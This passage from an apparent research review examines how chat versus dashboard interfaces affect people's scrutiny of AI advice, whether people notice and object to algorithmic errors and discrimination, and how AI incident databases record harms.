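| Average time (minutes) | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |
| Agreement with the AI | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| RAIR | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| RSR | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Final accuracy | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

People who used the GPT-4 chatbot kept 11% of their right answers when the AI contradicted them, against 29% for people who used the dashboard. The difference was statistically significant when He and colleagues compared the two groups directly. The menu chatbots did not differ significantly from the dashboard. Taking turns with a machine may therefore matter less than the fluent text a language model writes. But the GPT-4 chatbot also let people phrase their own questions, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that freedom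 from the effect of fluent text.

The GPT-4 results warrant some caution because He and colleagues added that group as a follow-up outside their registered plan. The scores are also coarse because each person saw only three wrong verdicts. RSR is undefined for anyone who started out wrong on all three, so the averages depend on how researchers treat those people. On the other hand, the result went against the researchers' prediction that conversation would help.

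Adding explanations reduced people's resistance to wrong advice more than changing the dashboard into a chat did. RSR, which measures that resistance, was 0.28 lower in the dashboard group than in the verdict-only group, and another 0.18 lower in the GPT-4 chatbot group. The verdict-only group, which resisted wrong advice best, was in the position most like that of a clerk who receives a label.

They were not much better at telling wrong advice from right, however. The published averages allow a rough calculation of how often each group rejected each kind of verdict. Because there were only two possible answers, a person who disagreed with the AI was right exactly when the AI was wrong. As shares of all decisions, then:

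- wrong verdicts rejected + right verdicts rejected = 1 − agreement
- wrong verdicts rejected − right verdicts rejected = accuracy − 0.70

For the GPT-4 chatbot, the sum is 0.11 and the difference is −0.07, so the wrong verdicts people rejected made up 0.02 of all verdicts, and the right ones they rejected made up 0.09. Since 30% of the verdicts were wrong and 70% were right, people rejected about 7% of the wrong verdicts (0.02 ÷ 0.30) and 13% of the right ones (0.09 ÷ 0.70).

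| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Menu chatbot | Steering chatbot | GPT-4 chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts rejected | 30% | 15% | 13% | 15% | 7% |
| Right verdicts rejected | 24% | 14% | 10% | 15% | 13% |

Rounding in the averages could move the figures for wrong verdicts by almost two percentage points either way, but the verdict-only group still seems to have resisted wrong advice mainly because it resisted advice in general. The dashboard made people agree with the AI more often whether it was right or wrong. Users of the GPT-4 chatbot rejected right verdicts about as often as the dashboard group did, but they rejected only about 12 of 183 wrong verdicts, compared with about 27 of 183 for the dashboard group. If that difference is real, the chatbot made people worse at spotting the AI's errors and not just more likely to agree with it.

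Final accuracy hardly changed, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Someone who followed the AI every time would have scored 0.70, higher than any group did. So deferring to the AI did little harm to the quality of the loan decisions. It is still a problem when the person's job is to find the AI's mistakes, because someone who always agrees with the AI won't find any.

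The problem was not visible in trust ratings or time spent. The GPT-4 group did not report more trust in the AI than the dashboard group, and it spent almost twice as long on the experiment. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers who spent longer were more likely to find the defect. But some of the GPT-4 group's extra time was probably spent waiting, since each loan decision took an average of 13 calls to the language model. The GPT-4 group was also worse than the other groups that received explanations at identifying which facts had mattered most to the AI, so the longer conversations did not give people a better understanding of how it worked.

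### A second experiment with the same numbers

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* looks like a replication with more technical users. Fifty-seven people with experience of AI or machine learning audited 20 alerts from a system that detects attacks on drones. The system was right on 14 and wrong on six. The researchers mixed confident errors with hesitant correct answers so that people could not just trust the confident ones. One group saw only the system's verdict, another had a dashboard, and the third had a chatbot built on the language model Llama 3.1. The reported RSR was 0.57 with the verdict only, 0.29 with the dashboard and 0.11 with the chatbot. Accuracy was 0.62, 0.74 and 0.71, respectively.

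The significance tests in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* compare all three groups at once. A significant result means only that at least one group differs from another, and the drop from 0.57 to 0.29 could alone produce it. The paper reports no separate test of the chatbot against the dashboard, so it would not establish a difference between the two even if its figures were sound.

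A more serious problem is that the figures almost all match those of He and colleagues for the verdict-only, dashboard and GPT-4 groups. The averages and standard deviations for agreement, switching, RAIR and RSR are identical to two decimal places. All five test statistics are also identical, although He and colleagues calculated theirs from 306 people in five groups. Only two average accuracies and some of the p-values differ, and those p-values are what the same test statistics give for three groups instead of five.

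Two experiments with different people, tasks and numbers of decisions would not produce such a match by chance. Whatever the explanation, the drone figures should not count as independent support for the loan experiment. For now, therefore, only one unregistered comparison between two groups of 61 people supports the claim that a fluent chatbot makes people resist wrong advice less than a dashboard does.

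### The same text as a page or a chat

Experiments on reading give some independent support. *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments with 1,222 people. Participants received short texts on general knowledge from what looked or sounded like ChatGPT, the voice assistant Alexa or Wikipedia. The wording was the same in each case, but the chatbot appeared to type its answer live. Half the texts contained factual errors or contradicted themselves. Participants rated how accurate, trustworthy and believable each text was. A good checker would rate the faulty texts clearly lower.

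In both experiments, people were worse at telling sound texts from faulty ones when they heard them from the voice assistant than when they read them as an encyclopedia entry. The difference between the typed chatbot and the encyclopedia was not significant in the first experiment (p = 0.21) but was in the second (p = 0.03). The second experiment also included versions without brand names. The pattern was the same in those, so the reputations of ChatGPT and Wikipedia don't seem to explain it.

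Anderl and colleagues also tested possible reasons. People found the chatbot's text no easier to process than the encyclopedia's, as expected given that the words were the same. But the chatbot gave them a stronger sense that they were dealing with an intelligent being (3.72 against 2.49 on a seven-point scale in the first experiment). This is consistent with the idea that people extend to chatbots the trust they give to human speakers. Ease of processing could still have contributed in the loan experiment, where the GPT-4 chatbot wrote new text instead of repeating what was on the dashboard.

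Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026) found a similar result for health claims in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*. They showed 405 people in Poland two true and two false texts, presented as online articles, ChatGPT conversations or forum posts. One false text promoted drinking one's own urine as a therapy, and the other denied that most people with high blood pressure need medication. People found the false texts more credible as a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post than as an article.

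People write forum posts, so if forum posts and chatbot answers both make false claims more believable, the cause may be their conversational style rather than a special trust in AI. But there were only two false texts, so the result could depend on those particular claims. For example, advice to drink urine may look more out of place in an article than in a forum post.

In both studies, people read or listened but could not reply. That isolates the effect of presentation, but it also removes the main tool a chatbot gives a sceptical user, which is the ability to ask questions. People who could have asked for a source might have caught more of the errors.

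### Managers who preferred to verify

Convenience alone may not make experienced users willing to rely on a chatbot. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) gave 134 industrial decision-makers either a dashboard or a GPT-4o chatbot, both with access to the same year of simulated factory data. Participants completed three tasks of increasing difficulty and rated after each how likely they would be to act on the information alone. These ratings did not differ reliably between the two interfaces (p = 0.44), nor did ratings of how likely they would be to act after a colleague's second opinion. Participants were more willing to rely on the chatbot than on the dashboard only if they could first verify the information with another analytical tool (p = 0.009).

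This is weaker evidence against overreliance than it may seem. Only the chatbot used AI, so the experiment compared AI in a chat window with ordinary charts, not two ways of presenting the same AI's output. Figliè and colleagues also asked managers what they intended to do, but did not test whether they would accept planted errors. A manager might intend to verify an answer but skip the check when a production line is waiting.

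An earlier, smaller exploratory study, *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026), found similar caution. Participants often liked the chatbot for its usefulness and efficiency, but preferences shifted towards the dashboard when they were asked which interface they would use if they wanted to be confident. Many felt that the dashboard stayed closer to data they could inspect. The study contrasts this with Spatola (2024), in which chatbots that gave direct answers increased people's actual reliance, particularly under time pressure. The two findings are compatible if people know they should check a chatbot but do it less when they are in a hurry.

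### When conversation makes people more critical

People sometimes notice a problem in a conversation that they would miss on a page of information. *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* describes an experiment in which people judged how likely they were to dine at a restaurant. Some of them were not told the restaurant's grade, where A was good and C was bad. People were more likely to mention the missing grade, and reacted more negatively to its absence, when they learned about the restaurant through a conversation than through a listing like those on the review site Yelp. A pause in the conversation made them even more likely to mention it.

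Conversation may help with the errors of omission that people make with displays. The students in Skitka's study missed events that their aid failed to announce, partly because nothing on the screen prompted them to look. In a conversation, a question that isn't properly answered can provide that prompt. But this only helps if somebody asks the right question. If nobody asks about a risk and the chatbot doesn't mention it, the user gets no more prompting than a display would have given.

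Laban and Araujo (2022), in *Don't Take it Personally*, expected people to resist a chatbot that made recommendations from their personal data. They gave 266 Americans restaurant recommendations, either from a chatbot named Emma, which greeted them and spoke in the first person, or from an ordinary website. Some participants read that the recommendations were based on their own answers, and others that they were based on their online behaviour and social media.

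When the recommendations were based on people's own answers, Emma's users rated themselves about 0.8 points more likely to follow them than the website's users did, on a seven-point scale and after adjusting for trust, perceived risk and sense of control. When the recommendations were based on tracking, this advantage disappeared. The researchers had expected Emma to meet more resistance than the website in that case, but it did not. Human-like cues did not affect how trustworthy or risky people found the system.

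These results are still weak evidence that people scrutinized Emma more. Emma's users were about 0.8 points less willing to follow recommendations based on tracking than those based on their own answers, while the website's users made almost no such distinction. People may be more sensitive to how a system got its information when it talks to them like an acquaintance. But the restaurants were fictional and none of the recommendations was wrong, so the experiment measured willingness to follow recommendations and did not test whether people could spot an error.

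People seem to notice evasion and intrusive use of their data at least as well in conversation as elsewhere, but they seem to notice false content less well when it comes in fluent conversation. For typed chat, the evidence for this second effect is limited to a few experiments with small or inconsistent effects. Giving a system a name or a human-like description has no dependable effect on vigilance.

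### Why coverage could outweigh the difference

These experiments did not measure coverage, because the researchers put every output in front of someone and did not let people decide whether to look. At work, an interface could make people check more or less often, as well as changing how well they check. In the factory experiment, people finished the easiest task in about 81 seconds with the chatbot and 118 with the dashboard, so a chatbot might encourage more frequent checks of simple matters. In the loan experiment, the chatbots took much longer than the dashboard, which would discourage checks.

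A system that works in the background differs from both of these interfaces because it can produce thousands of results, such as scores, that no one opens. A chatbot normally answers because somebody asked, so its answer usually has a reader.

The loan experiment suggests how many more outputs people would have to look at to make up for checking them less critically. Participants rejected about 15% of wrong verdicts with the dashboard, 7% with the GPT-4 chatbot, and 30% when they saw only the verdict. If those rates held elsewhere, people would have to look at a little over twice as many outputs with the chatbot as with the dashboard to catch the same share of errors, and between four and five times as many as with the verdict alone.

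Suppose staff sample one in 50 of a background system's results and reject 30% of the wrong ones they see. They catch 0.6% of its errors. If a chatbot's users read every answer and reject 7% of the wrong ones, they catch more than ten times as large a share of errors, even though they read much less critically.

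## Whether affected people notice an algorithm and object to its errors

People affected by an AI system can help catch its errors at little cost to the organization that runs it. If a company checks one result in 50, people may receive the other 49 and complain about any that look wrong. A complaint can also make a response more likely, because it gives an overseer a specific case to investigate.

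To complain about an AI system, a person has to know that it acted, recognize that it did something wrong and know whom to blame. A chatbot's user sees a faulty answer on the screen, under the product's name. Someone rejected because of a risk score may see only a letter, which looks the same whether the score was right or wrong and may not mention software.

A rejected applicant can appeal without knowing that software was involved, and the appeal may correct that one decision. But if neither the applicant nor the official hearing it suspects a scoring error, nobody has a reason to check other people's files for the same error. Because software faults tend to repeat, the appeal then loses most of its potential value.

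Chatbots can also harm people who never see the chat. Suppose a manager asks a chatbot to summarize 40 job applications, and it leaves out one candidate's best qualification. The manager sees the faulty summary, but the candidate sees only a rejection. The candidate is no more able to complain than if a ranking program had made the mistake.

### Awareness of AI in general and of particular uses

Almost all adults in the US and UK have heard of AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 96% of US adults had heard or read at least a little about it and 48% had heard a lot, up from 26% in 2022. A 2025/26 survey by DSIT, Britain's science and technology department, put general awareness at 97% of UK adults.

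Far more people have heard of chatbots than of the AI that organizations use to assess people. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) reports that, of 3,513 UK residents surveyed in November 2024, 61% had heard of large language models such as ChatGPT, but only 24% had heard of AI that assesses loan repayment risk and 18% of AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits. Organizations were already using AI for both.

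Most respondents had heard of facial recognition in policing (90%) and driverless cars (93%), so the lack of a chat interface can't fully explain why fewer had heard of loan and welfare assessments. The Ada Lovelace Institute links high awareness to media coverage, so publicity can make people aware of a system they never talk to. Loan and welfare assessments had received much less coverage.

A more recent survey suggests that knowledge of government AI is still poor. According to Government Transformation's *Majority of UK adults unaware of how government uses AI, research finds*, 75% of 1,000 UK adults could not name any way the government was using AI in 2026. This figure is not comparable with the 18% for welfare assessments, because naming a use from memory is harder than recognizing one in a questionnaire. Appian, the automation company that commissioned the survey, has a commercial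 interest in the subject.

Gallup (2025) reported that nearly all Americans regularly used products with AI features, but almost two-thirds did not realize it. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI* notes that these products included navigation apps and virtual assistants. People can still object to the errors of such products if they can tell that a program made a choice. A driver who doesn't think of a navigation app as AI knows that the app chose the route, and can report a wrong turn.

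People can distrust AI in general without knowing whether it has wronged them. In a student survey with 100 responses, *AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026) found that 89% agreed that algorithms can be biased and only 16% were comfortable with AI in hiring, but their reports of personally experiencing bias were mixed. A student who knows that hiring software can be unfair still can't tell from one rejection whether the software treated them unfairly.

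The harms people report are also likely to be the ones they can see. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, the most commonly reported were false information (61%), financial fraud (58%) and deepfakes (58%). A survey of this kind can't measure how many people received a wrong score and never suspected it.

### Whom Facebook users blamed for missing posts

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois. They asked, for example, whether a public post by an imaginary friend would appear in the participant's news feed. Twenty-five participants (62.5%) did not know that Facebook left some posts out. When they missed a post, they thought they had scrolled too quickly or visited too rarely.

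The researchers then used a tool called FeedVis to show participants everything their friends had posted beside what Facebook had displayed. Seven of the unaware participants had assumed that certain friends didn't post. Others had drawn conclusions about their friendships, like the participant quoted in the paper's title, who never saw a friend's posts and took this to mean that they weren't close.

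These mistaken explanations discourage complaints more than having no explanation would, because people who blame their own scrolling or a friend's coldness for the missing posts have no reason to ask Facebook about them.

Most of the 15 participants who knew about the filter had worked it out for themselves. Twelve had noticed that they saw much more of some friends than of others, and seven had reasoned that there was too much material for Facebook to show it all. Some gave both reasons. Only three had learned of it from other people or the news. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group knew, because Facebook gave them statistics on how many people each post had reached.

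Seeing more of the filter's effects did not seem to make people more likely to notice it. Aware and unaware participants did not differ noticeably in how long they had been members, how many friends they had or what share of their friends' posts Facebook showed them, though with only 40 people, Eslami and colleagues could have missed modest differences. The aware participants did visit Facebook more often, about 27 times a day on average compared with seven for the unaware, but curious people may both use Facebook more and investigate it more.

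Many participants were angry or dissatisfied when they saw the missing posts, especially those from close friends and family. Yet more than half came to appreciate the filter during the session, because much of what it hid didn't interest them. Given the chance to correct it, participants moved an average of 43% of their friends to a different visibility level but changed only 17% of the individual posts.

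Two to six months later, 30 participants answered a follow-up email, and 21 of them said they had started trying to influence what they saw. Some sorted posts by date, while others "liked" a friend's posts so that more would appear. One participant had stopped using Facebook. Most of these people were adjusting their own feeds rather than objecting, so an algorithm's developer may receive no complaint even when people notice the algorithm and dislike what it does.

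### Errors that don't look like breakdowns

A well-known idea about infrastructure suggests that people would notice background systems when they fail. In *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure*, Star and Ruhleder (1996) studied a computer system built for about 1,400 biologists. They listed eight characteristics of infrastructure, including that it supports work invisibly and becomes visible when it breaks down. For example, people notice a server when it crashes and a bridge when it washes away.

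This applies well to AI systems that stop working. If DWP's vulnerability scanner produced no list one morning, the staff who review the list would notice. But when the scanner overlooks a letter from someone in danger, the list still arrives on time and in the usual format. Facebook's feed also kept loading while it hid posts that people wanted to see. All but one participant in Eslami and colleagues' study used Facebook at least daily, yet most had not noticed the filter.

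People recognize an algorithm's error only if they expected a different result. In 2020, British exam authorities used an algorithm to set students' grades. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025) recounts that it tended to give state-school students lower grades than their teachers had, while private-school students were more likely to have their grades raised. Days of angry protest followed, although the algorithm had no conversational interface. Students could compare their results with their teachers' assessments, and getting their results at the same time made it easier to compare them with each other's. A rejected job applicant usually has no such assessment and doesn't know the other applicants.

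Star and Ruhleder also argued that whether something counts as infrastructure depends on who is looking at it. A cook takes the water supply for granted, while a plumber works on it directly. Facebook's page managers were more like the plumber, because their statistics exposed a filter that other users took for granted.

Infrastructure can also be visible while it works. *Internet-human infrastructures* (2020) describes StreetNet, a computer network that volunteers in Havana run through cables strung between houses, where anyone in the street can see them. Software has no such cables, so its visibility depends more on what designers choose to show. A design that keeps users unaware of a filter also removes the cues they would need in order to complain, though a paper by Eslami and collaborators (2014) noted that some people regard this ignorance as a sign of successful design.

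### Why biased algorithms cause less outrage

Even when people learn that an algorithm has done wrong, they may object less than they would to a person who did the same thing. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) tested this in eight studies of hiring. In a typical study, participants read that a technology company hired almost no women because women had received lower ratings at the first stage. Some participants read that a human resources specialist gave the ratings, and others that an algorithm called SigmaEvalu8 did.

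Seven of the eight studies compared an algorithm with a human. Ratings run from 0 to 100 unless the table gives another scale.

| Study | People analysed | What they rated | Algorithm | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 230 | Prejudiced motive | 54.0 | 72.4 |
| 2 | 770 | Outrage at the discrimination | 61.1 | 73.4 |
| 3 | 458 | Outrage at the company, before → after learning of the discrimination | 23.6 → 64.5 | 11.4 → 60.2 |
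| 4 | 211 | Negative view of a company that discriminated | 54.4 | 59.7 |
| 5 | 155 | Outrage among technology workers (1–7) | 6.16 | 6.60 |
| 6 | 783 | Outrage at the discrimination (1–7) | 5.52 | 5.85 |
| 8 | 225 | Company's liability for intentional discrimination | 49.1 | 66.6 |

The effect of the algorithm on outrage is probably real but modest. In Study 2, the difference was d = 0.42, where d is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of people's answers. The first 240 participants showed no significant difference (p = 0.098), so the researchers recruited several hundred more. They did the same in Study 6. Enlarging a sample after a non-significant result makes a false positive more likely, but both results remained significant after a correction for this. Five further experiments found the same pattern for discrimination by sex, race or age, with effects from 0.26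 to 0.80. The smallest effect came from the largest sample, 1,503 people chosen to resemble the UK population, so the effect among the general public may be near the lower end of that range.

Bigman and colleagues attribute the difference to perceived motive. People are less likely to think that an algorithm dislikes women, and so are less angry when it rates women lower. In Study 2, participants rated the algorithm's motive as 15.3 points less prejudiced than the HR specialist's. Each extra point of perceived prejudice went with about 0.85 points of outrage:

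15.3 × 0.85 ≈ 13 points

That is enough to explain the whole 12.3-point gap in outrage. But this calculation, known as a mediation analysis, assumes that perceived prejudice causes outrage. People who readily see prejudice may also anger easily, so the 0.85 may partly reflect differences between people.

Study 6 tested the explanation more directly by changing what participants knew about the programmers. When the algorithm came from a company known for treating women badly, outrage averaged 5.83 out of 7, almost the same as for a human (5.85). When it came from a company run by women that treated both sexes equally, outrage fell to 4.96. Learning that a sexist company built an algorithm can make people about as angry as they would be at a person, though Bigman and colleagues acknowledge that some of the anger may have been at the company itself.

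If motive matters, people should also give algorithms less credit for doing good, and Study 4 found that they did. When a company hired unusually many women, participants viewed it less positively if the cause was an algorithm (41.9) than if it was an HR specialist (50.8).

Study 5 tested whether people who work with technology would react differently, using 155 employees of Norwegian firms that provide technology to banks and other businesses. They too were less outraged by the algorithm (d = 0.34), though their outrage at it still averaged more than 6 on a seven-point scale. The gap was largest among people who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI, and people with below-average knowledge showed none. If this holds more widely, the people best able to diagnose a biased algorithm may also be less angered by it. But participants rated their own knowledge, and this was the only one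 of the eight studies that the researchers did not preregister.

Participants in all eight studies were onlookers, but most complaints would presumably come from the people who lost out. There is weak evidence that the two groups react differently. In the large UK sample, men were clearly less outraged when an algorithm discriminated against women than when a person did, but the difference among women was smaller and just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052).

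### Objections to using an algorithm at all

In Study 3, however, people objected to the algorithm before they knew of any discrimination. At that stage, outrage at the company averaged 23.6 among those who had read that an algorithm screened applications and 11.4 among those who had read that an HR specialist did. Participants also found screening by the algorithm less acceptable (57.4, compared with 73.4 for the HR specialist).

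Participants then learned that the screening discriminated against women. Outrage at the company rose by about 41 points when an algorithm had done the screening and 49 when a specialist had. The smaller increase for the algorithm fits the other studies, but outrage at the company that used it had started higher, so the final scores did not differ significantly.

A company deciding whether to use hiring software at all would care more about the starting level of anger, because it would want to know how many people object to the software. An auditor looking for faults would learn more from the increase, because people who dislike all hiring algorithms would complain about a fair one too. The figures should be treated with some caution, since asking people about their anger twice may have affected the second answer.

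*The Technology of Outrage* (2024) suggests that people initially object because they find it dehumanizing when a machine with no understanding of fairness makes a decision that seems to call for a conscience. This would apply to a chatbot that screened applicants as much as to a scoring program. But people can feel this anger only if they know about the machine. The participants who objected to the algorithm in Study 3 knew about it because the researchers had described it, whereas most people in the UK have not heard that AI assesses loans or welfare claims.

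### Describing an algorithm as human-like

Study 7 comes closest of the eight studies to testing the effect of human-like presentation. The 737 participants included in the analysis all read about the same discriminatory algorithm. One group read that it was like a human on a hiring committee, with its own tastes, feelings and opinions. The other group read that it was a tool for calculating which features predicted good performance.

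The human-like description made people see more prejudice in the algorithm (59.8 against 46.4) but left outrage unchanged (51.8 against 52.1). Bigman and colleagues estimate that the rise in perceived prejudice would have added about nine points of outrage on its own. But among people who perceived the same amount of prejudice, those who had read the human-like description were about nine points less outraged. The researchers suggest that human-likeness also encourages trust and forgiveness, which cancelled out the extra outrage.

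They did not measure trust or forgiveness, however, and there is a simpler explanation. People who had just read that an algorithm formed human-like preferences might agree that it was prejudiced because the two descriptions are so similar. They might not blame it more, so their outrage would stay the same. But because people who see more prejudice generally report more outrage, the mediation analysis would still predict a rise in outrage from the higher prejudice ratings, and would have to include an equal and opposite effect to explain why outrage did not rise. The evidence is therefore stronger for the unchanged outrage than for the two opposing effects.

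Other experiments suggest that human-likeness can make people judge AI more harshly. *Moral deficiency in AI decision-making* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Laakasuo and colleagues in which people judged an AI's unfair behaviour more strictly when it had a name or simulated emotions. Hu and colleagues found that people responded more strongly to an AI's wrongdoing when it had human-like features and the researchers had also tried to raise people's expectations of AI. Study 7 used only a description and did not try to raise expectations, which may explain the different result.

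These findings don't show whether people complain more about chatbots, because both groups in Study 7 read about a program that scored applications in the background, and neither talked with it.

### Whether outrage leads to complaints

Outrage helps oversight only if people act on it. Xu, Yu and Peng (2022), in *Algorithmic discrimination causes less desire for moral punishment than human discrimination*, found in six experiments that people had less desire to punish an algorithm that discriminated than a person who did. Hu and colleagues measured three parts of people's reactions to discrimination by education, age and sex. These are the averages across the three kinds:

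| Reaction | AI | Human | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral judgment | 4.68 | 5.18 | 0.50 |
| Emotion | 4.24 | 5.32 | 1.08 |
| Inclination to act | 4.00 | 5.15 | 1.15 |

The gap in people's inclination to act was more than twice the gap in moral judgment, so people may agree that an algorithm did wrong and still be less ready to act. Hu and colleagues also review experiments by Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021) that measured something close to a complaint. People were less willing to sign a petition against a discriminatory system when it was an algorithm.

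In *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm*, Eng and Yam found that people hold machines responsible and punish them, but feel less sense of justice than when they punish a person. People who expect little satisfaction from complaining about an algorithm may not bother to do it.

However, people can direct their complaints at those responsible for the machine. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) suggests that people may underreact to discrimination by an AI system itself, but they did blame its developer and user more when it discriminated. Developers and users can correct the system, so less anger at an algorithm might do little harm to oversight, as long as people know which company built or used it.

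Study 5 by Bigman and colleagues is one of the few that measured support for audits. The Norwegian technology workers rated whether their company should carry out an internal audit, apologize publicly and try to hire more women. Their support did not differ significantly between the algorithm and the human. This is mildly reassuring, but a study with 155 people would fail to detect a difference as large as the one in outrage almost half the time.

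People did clearly distinguish between algorithms and humans when judging legal liability. In Study 8, 225 men read that rejected women were suing a company for intentional discrimination under US civil rights law. The men were less likely to hold the company liable when an algorithm, rather than a person, had rated the applicants. This does not necessarily mean they scrutinized the algorithm less. They had read that the claim requires proof of intentional prejudice, and low ratings from an algorithm are weaker evidence of that than low ratings from a person. US law also allows claims against hiring practices that unintentionally disadvantage women, but Study 8 did not ask about those.

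Lack of awareness probably prevents more complaints than lack of anger does. In Study 2, people were about 17% less outraged at the algorithm than at the human. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, about 60% fewer people had heard of AI in loan assessment than had heard of large language models. Neither figure measures complaints, and hearing about a technology is easier than recognizing it in one's own case. In the same survey, 65% said that procedures for appealing AI decisions would make them more comfortable with AI, and 61% said the same of information about how AI had made decisions about them. An appeal procedure without that information would mainly help people who already suspected a mistake.

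## Which harms reach incident databases and company disclosures

A person who recognizes an AI system's error may tell a journalist, a lawyer or a regulator, and the case may then enter a public database of AI incidents. Researchers and governments use these databases to judge where AI does harm. But the databases draw mainly on news reports, so they contain harms that somebody noticed, blamed on AI and made public. Companies also disclose AI risks in public filings to investors, but those filings have gaps too.

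### How three databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on people who send in reports, mostly news articles. Its editors accept a report if it describes an alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) traced 4,932 of the AIID's 5,866 submissions to 123 named contributors. Most contributors seem to submit articles they happen to read, though some search for cases.

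A few people therefore have a large influence on what the AIID contains. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) reports that one person, Daniel Atherton, had submitted 23% of the database's 657 incidents as of May 2024. In early 2026 Atherton searched Balkan news sites and fact-checking services for cases that the database had missed. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* for February to April 2026 lists 22 new records of scams, nine of them from Albania, Bulgaria, Croatia and Kosovo. At least seven of those nine describe events from 2023 or 2024. Anyone who counted records by the date they entered the database would mistake the increase in searching for an increase in Balkan scams in 2026.

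The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, automates the search for incidents with its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The monitor uses a platform that scans 150,000 news sources and collects over a million articles a day, according to the OECD. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor retrieves news events with tags such as "machine learning" or "facial recognition". Language models then sort them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated news. An article about a lender unfairly refusing loans may never get such a tag if the reporter didn't know that software made the decisions.

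In September 2026 the OECD monitor listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards. The AIID's numbering had reached 1,618 by the end of July, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* for May to July 2026. Part of the difference is duplication, because the OECD monitor groups articles about the same event only within a four-day window, so a lawsuit or follow-up story months later can appear as a new incident. Mengesha and colleagues also found that some of the monitor's entries were general articles about trends.

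The third database, AIAAIC ("AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies"), accepts submissions from anyone and reviews them before publication, as the AIID does. Its scope is wider because it covers algorithms and automation as well as AI, and controversies as well as harms. That scope should include the simple scoring formulas that many organizations use. But of the 905 incidents in the database in May 2024, Agarwal and Nene counted only 40 (4.4%) in banking and financial services, compared with 193 (21.3%) in media, entertainment, sports and the arts.

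In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough attempt to combine the three. They merged records of the same event and dropped OECD entries that described no actual harm, which left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. About two-thirds of these came from the OECD monitor alone.

### Six filters between a harm and a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six successive filters that an incident must pass through to reach a database, and they contrast two cases. In the first, an American chatbot produces a shocking reply that goes viral, and the company issues a public statement. In the second, a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalizes people who live in certain postcodes. No applicant can afford to pursue the matter, no journalist reports it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone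 having identified the pattern.

The first two filters are detection (noticing the harm) and attribution (recognizing that AI caused it). A chatbot user can do both as soon as they read a harmful reply. A rejected borrower sees only their own refusal, so they can't see the pattern of refusals across postcodes or tell that a model was involved.

Next, a record of the harm has to exist, last, and reach someone who will report it. The chatbot's user can take a screenshot and post it within minutes. Evidence of harm from the credit score is in the lender's files, which the lender has good reason to keep private, and the lender may delete old scores when it changes models.

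The last two filters depend on the databases. A database has to pick up the report, which is more likely for a viral story in English than for an article in a local paper. The report also has to fit the database's definition of an incident. The chatbot's reply fits easily, but an editor might not count a simple scoring formula as AI, or a pattern that built up over years as an event.

Small disadvantages at each filter multiply into a large one. The chances below are invented.

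| Filter | Chatbot's reply | Credit score |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can detect the harm | 80% | 20% |
| Someone attributes it to AI | 90% | 30% |
| A record exists and survives | 90% | 50% |
| The record reaches someone who reports it | 50% | 20% |
| A database captures the report | 50% | 30% |
| The report is within the database's scope | 100% | 90% |
| Harm passes all six filters | 16.2% | 0.162% |

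The chatbot's harm is 100 times as likely to enter the database, although its advantage at any one filter is never more than fourfold.

The two cases differ in much more than their interfaces, however, because the chatbot case is also sudden, American and in English. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, studied 1,331 incidents involving children and concluded that public reporting favours acute events over harms that build up slowly or in private. This makes some chatbot harms less likely to be reported too. For example, a teenager who becomes dependent on a companion chatbot over several months may never receive a single reply shocking enough to share as a screenshot.

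A chat interface makes a harm easier to detect, attribute and record, but harms from systems without one can also be recorded if they are severe and surprising enough. In one case that Jiao and colleagues describe, an AI weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun. The error became news after armed police handcuffed the student. If a guard had looked in the bag instead, the same error might never have been reported outside the school.

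### What kinds of system the records describe

Systems that generate images, voices or video account for about half of all incidents reported in the AIID, after a steep rise since 2022, according to an MIT tracker that uses a language model to classify every incident. Chatbots therefore do not dominate the database. The share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share due to a system's lack of capability or robustness fell. Reporters and researchers who lack the time to examine credit scores may be occupied with deepfakes rather than chatbots.

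Atherton's breakdown of the 109 records added from February to April 2026 gives a more detailed picture.

| Category | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Scams using synthetic media | 22 | 20% |
| Political misinformation and influence operations | 16 | 15% |
| Misuse of private data, identity or likeness | 12 | 11% |
| Synthetic sexual abuse and harassment | 11 | 10% |
| Fake citations and other errors in formal documents | 10 | 9% |
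| Chatbots and AI companions | 9 | 8% |
| Policing, public services and institutional decisions | 7 | 6% |
| Vehicles, robots and clinical devices | 7 | 6% |
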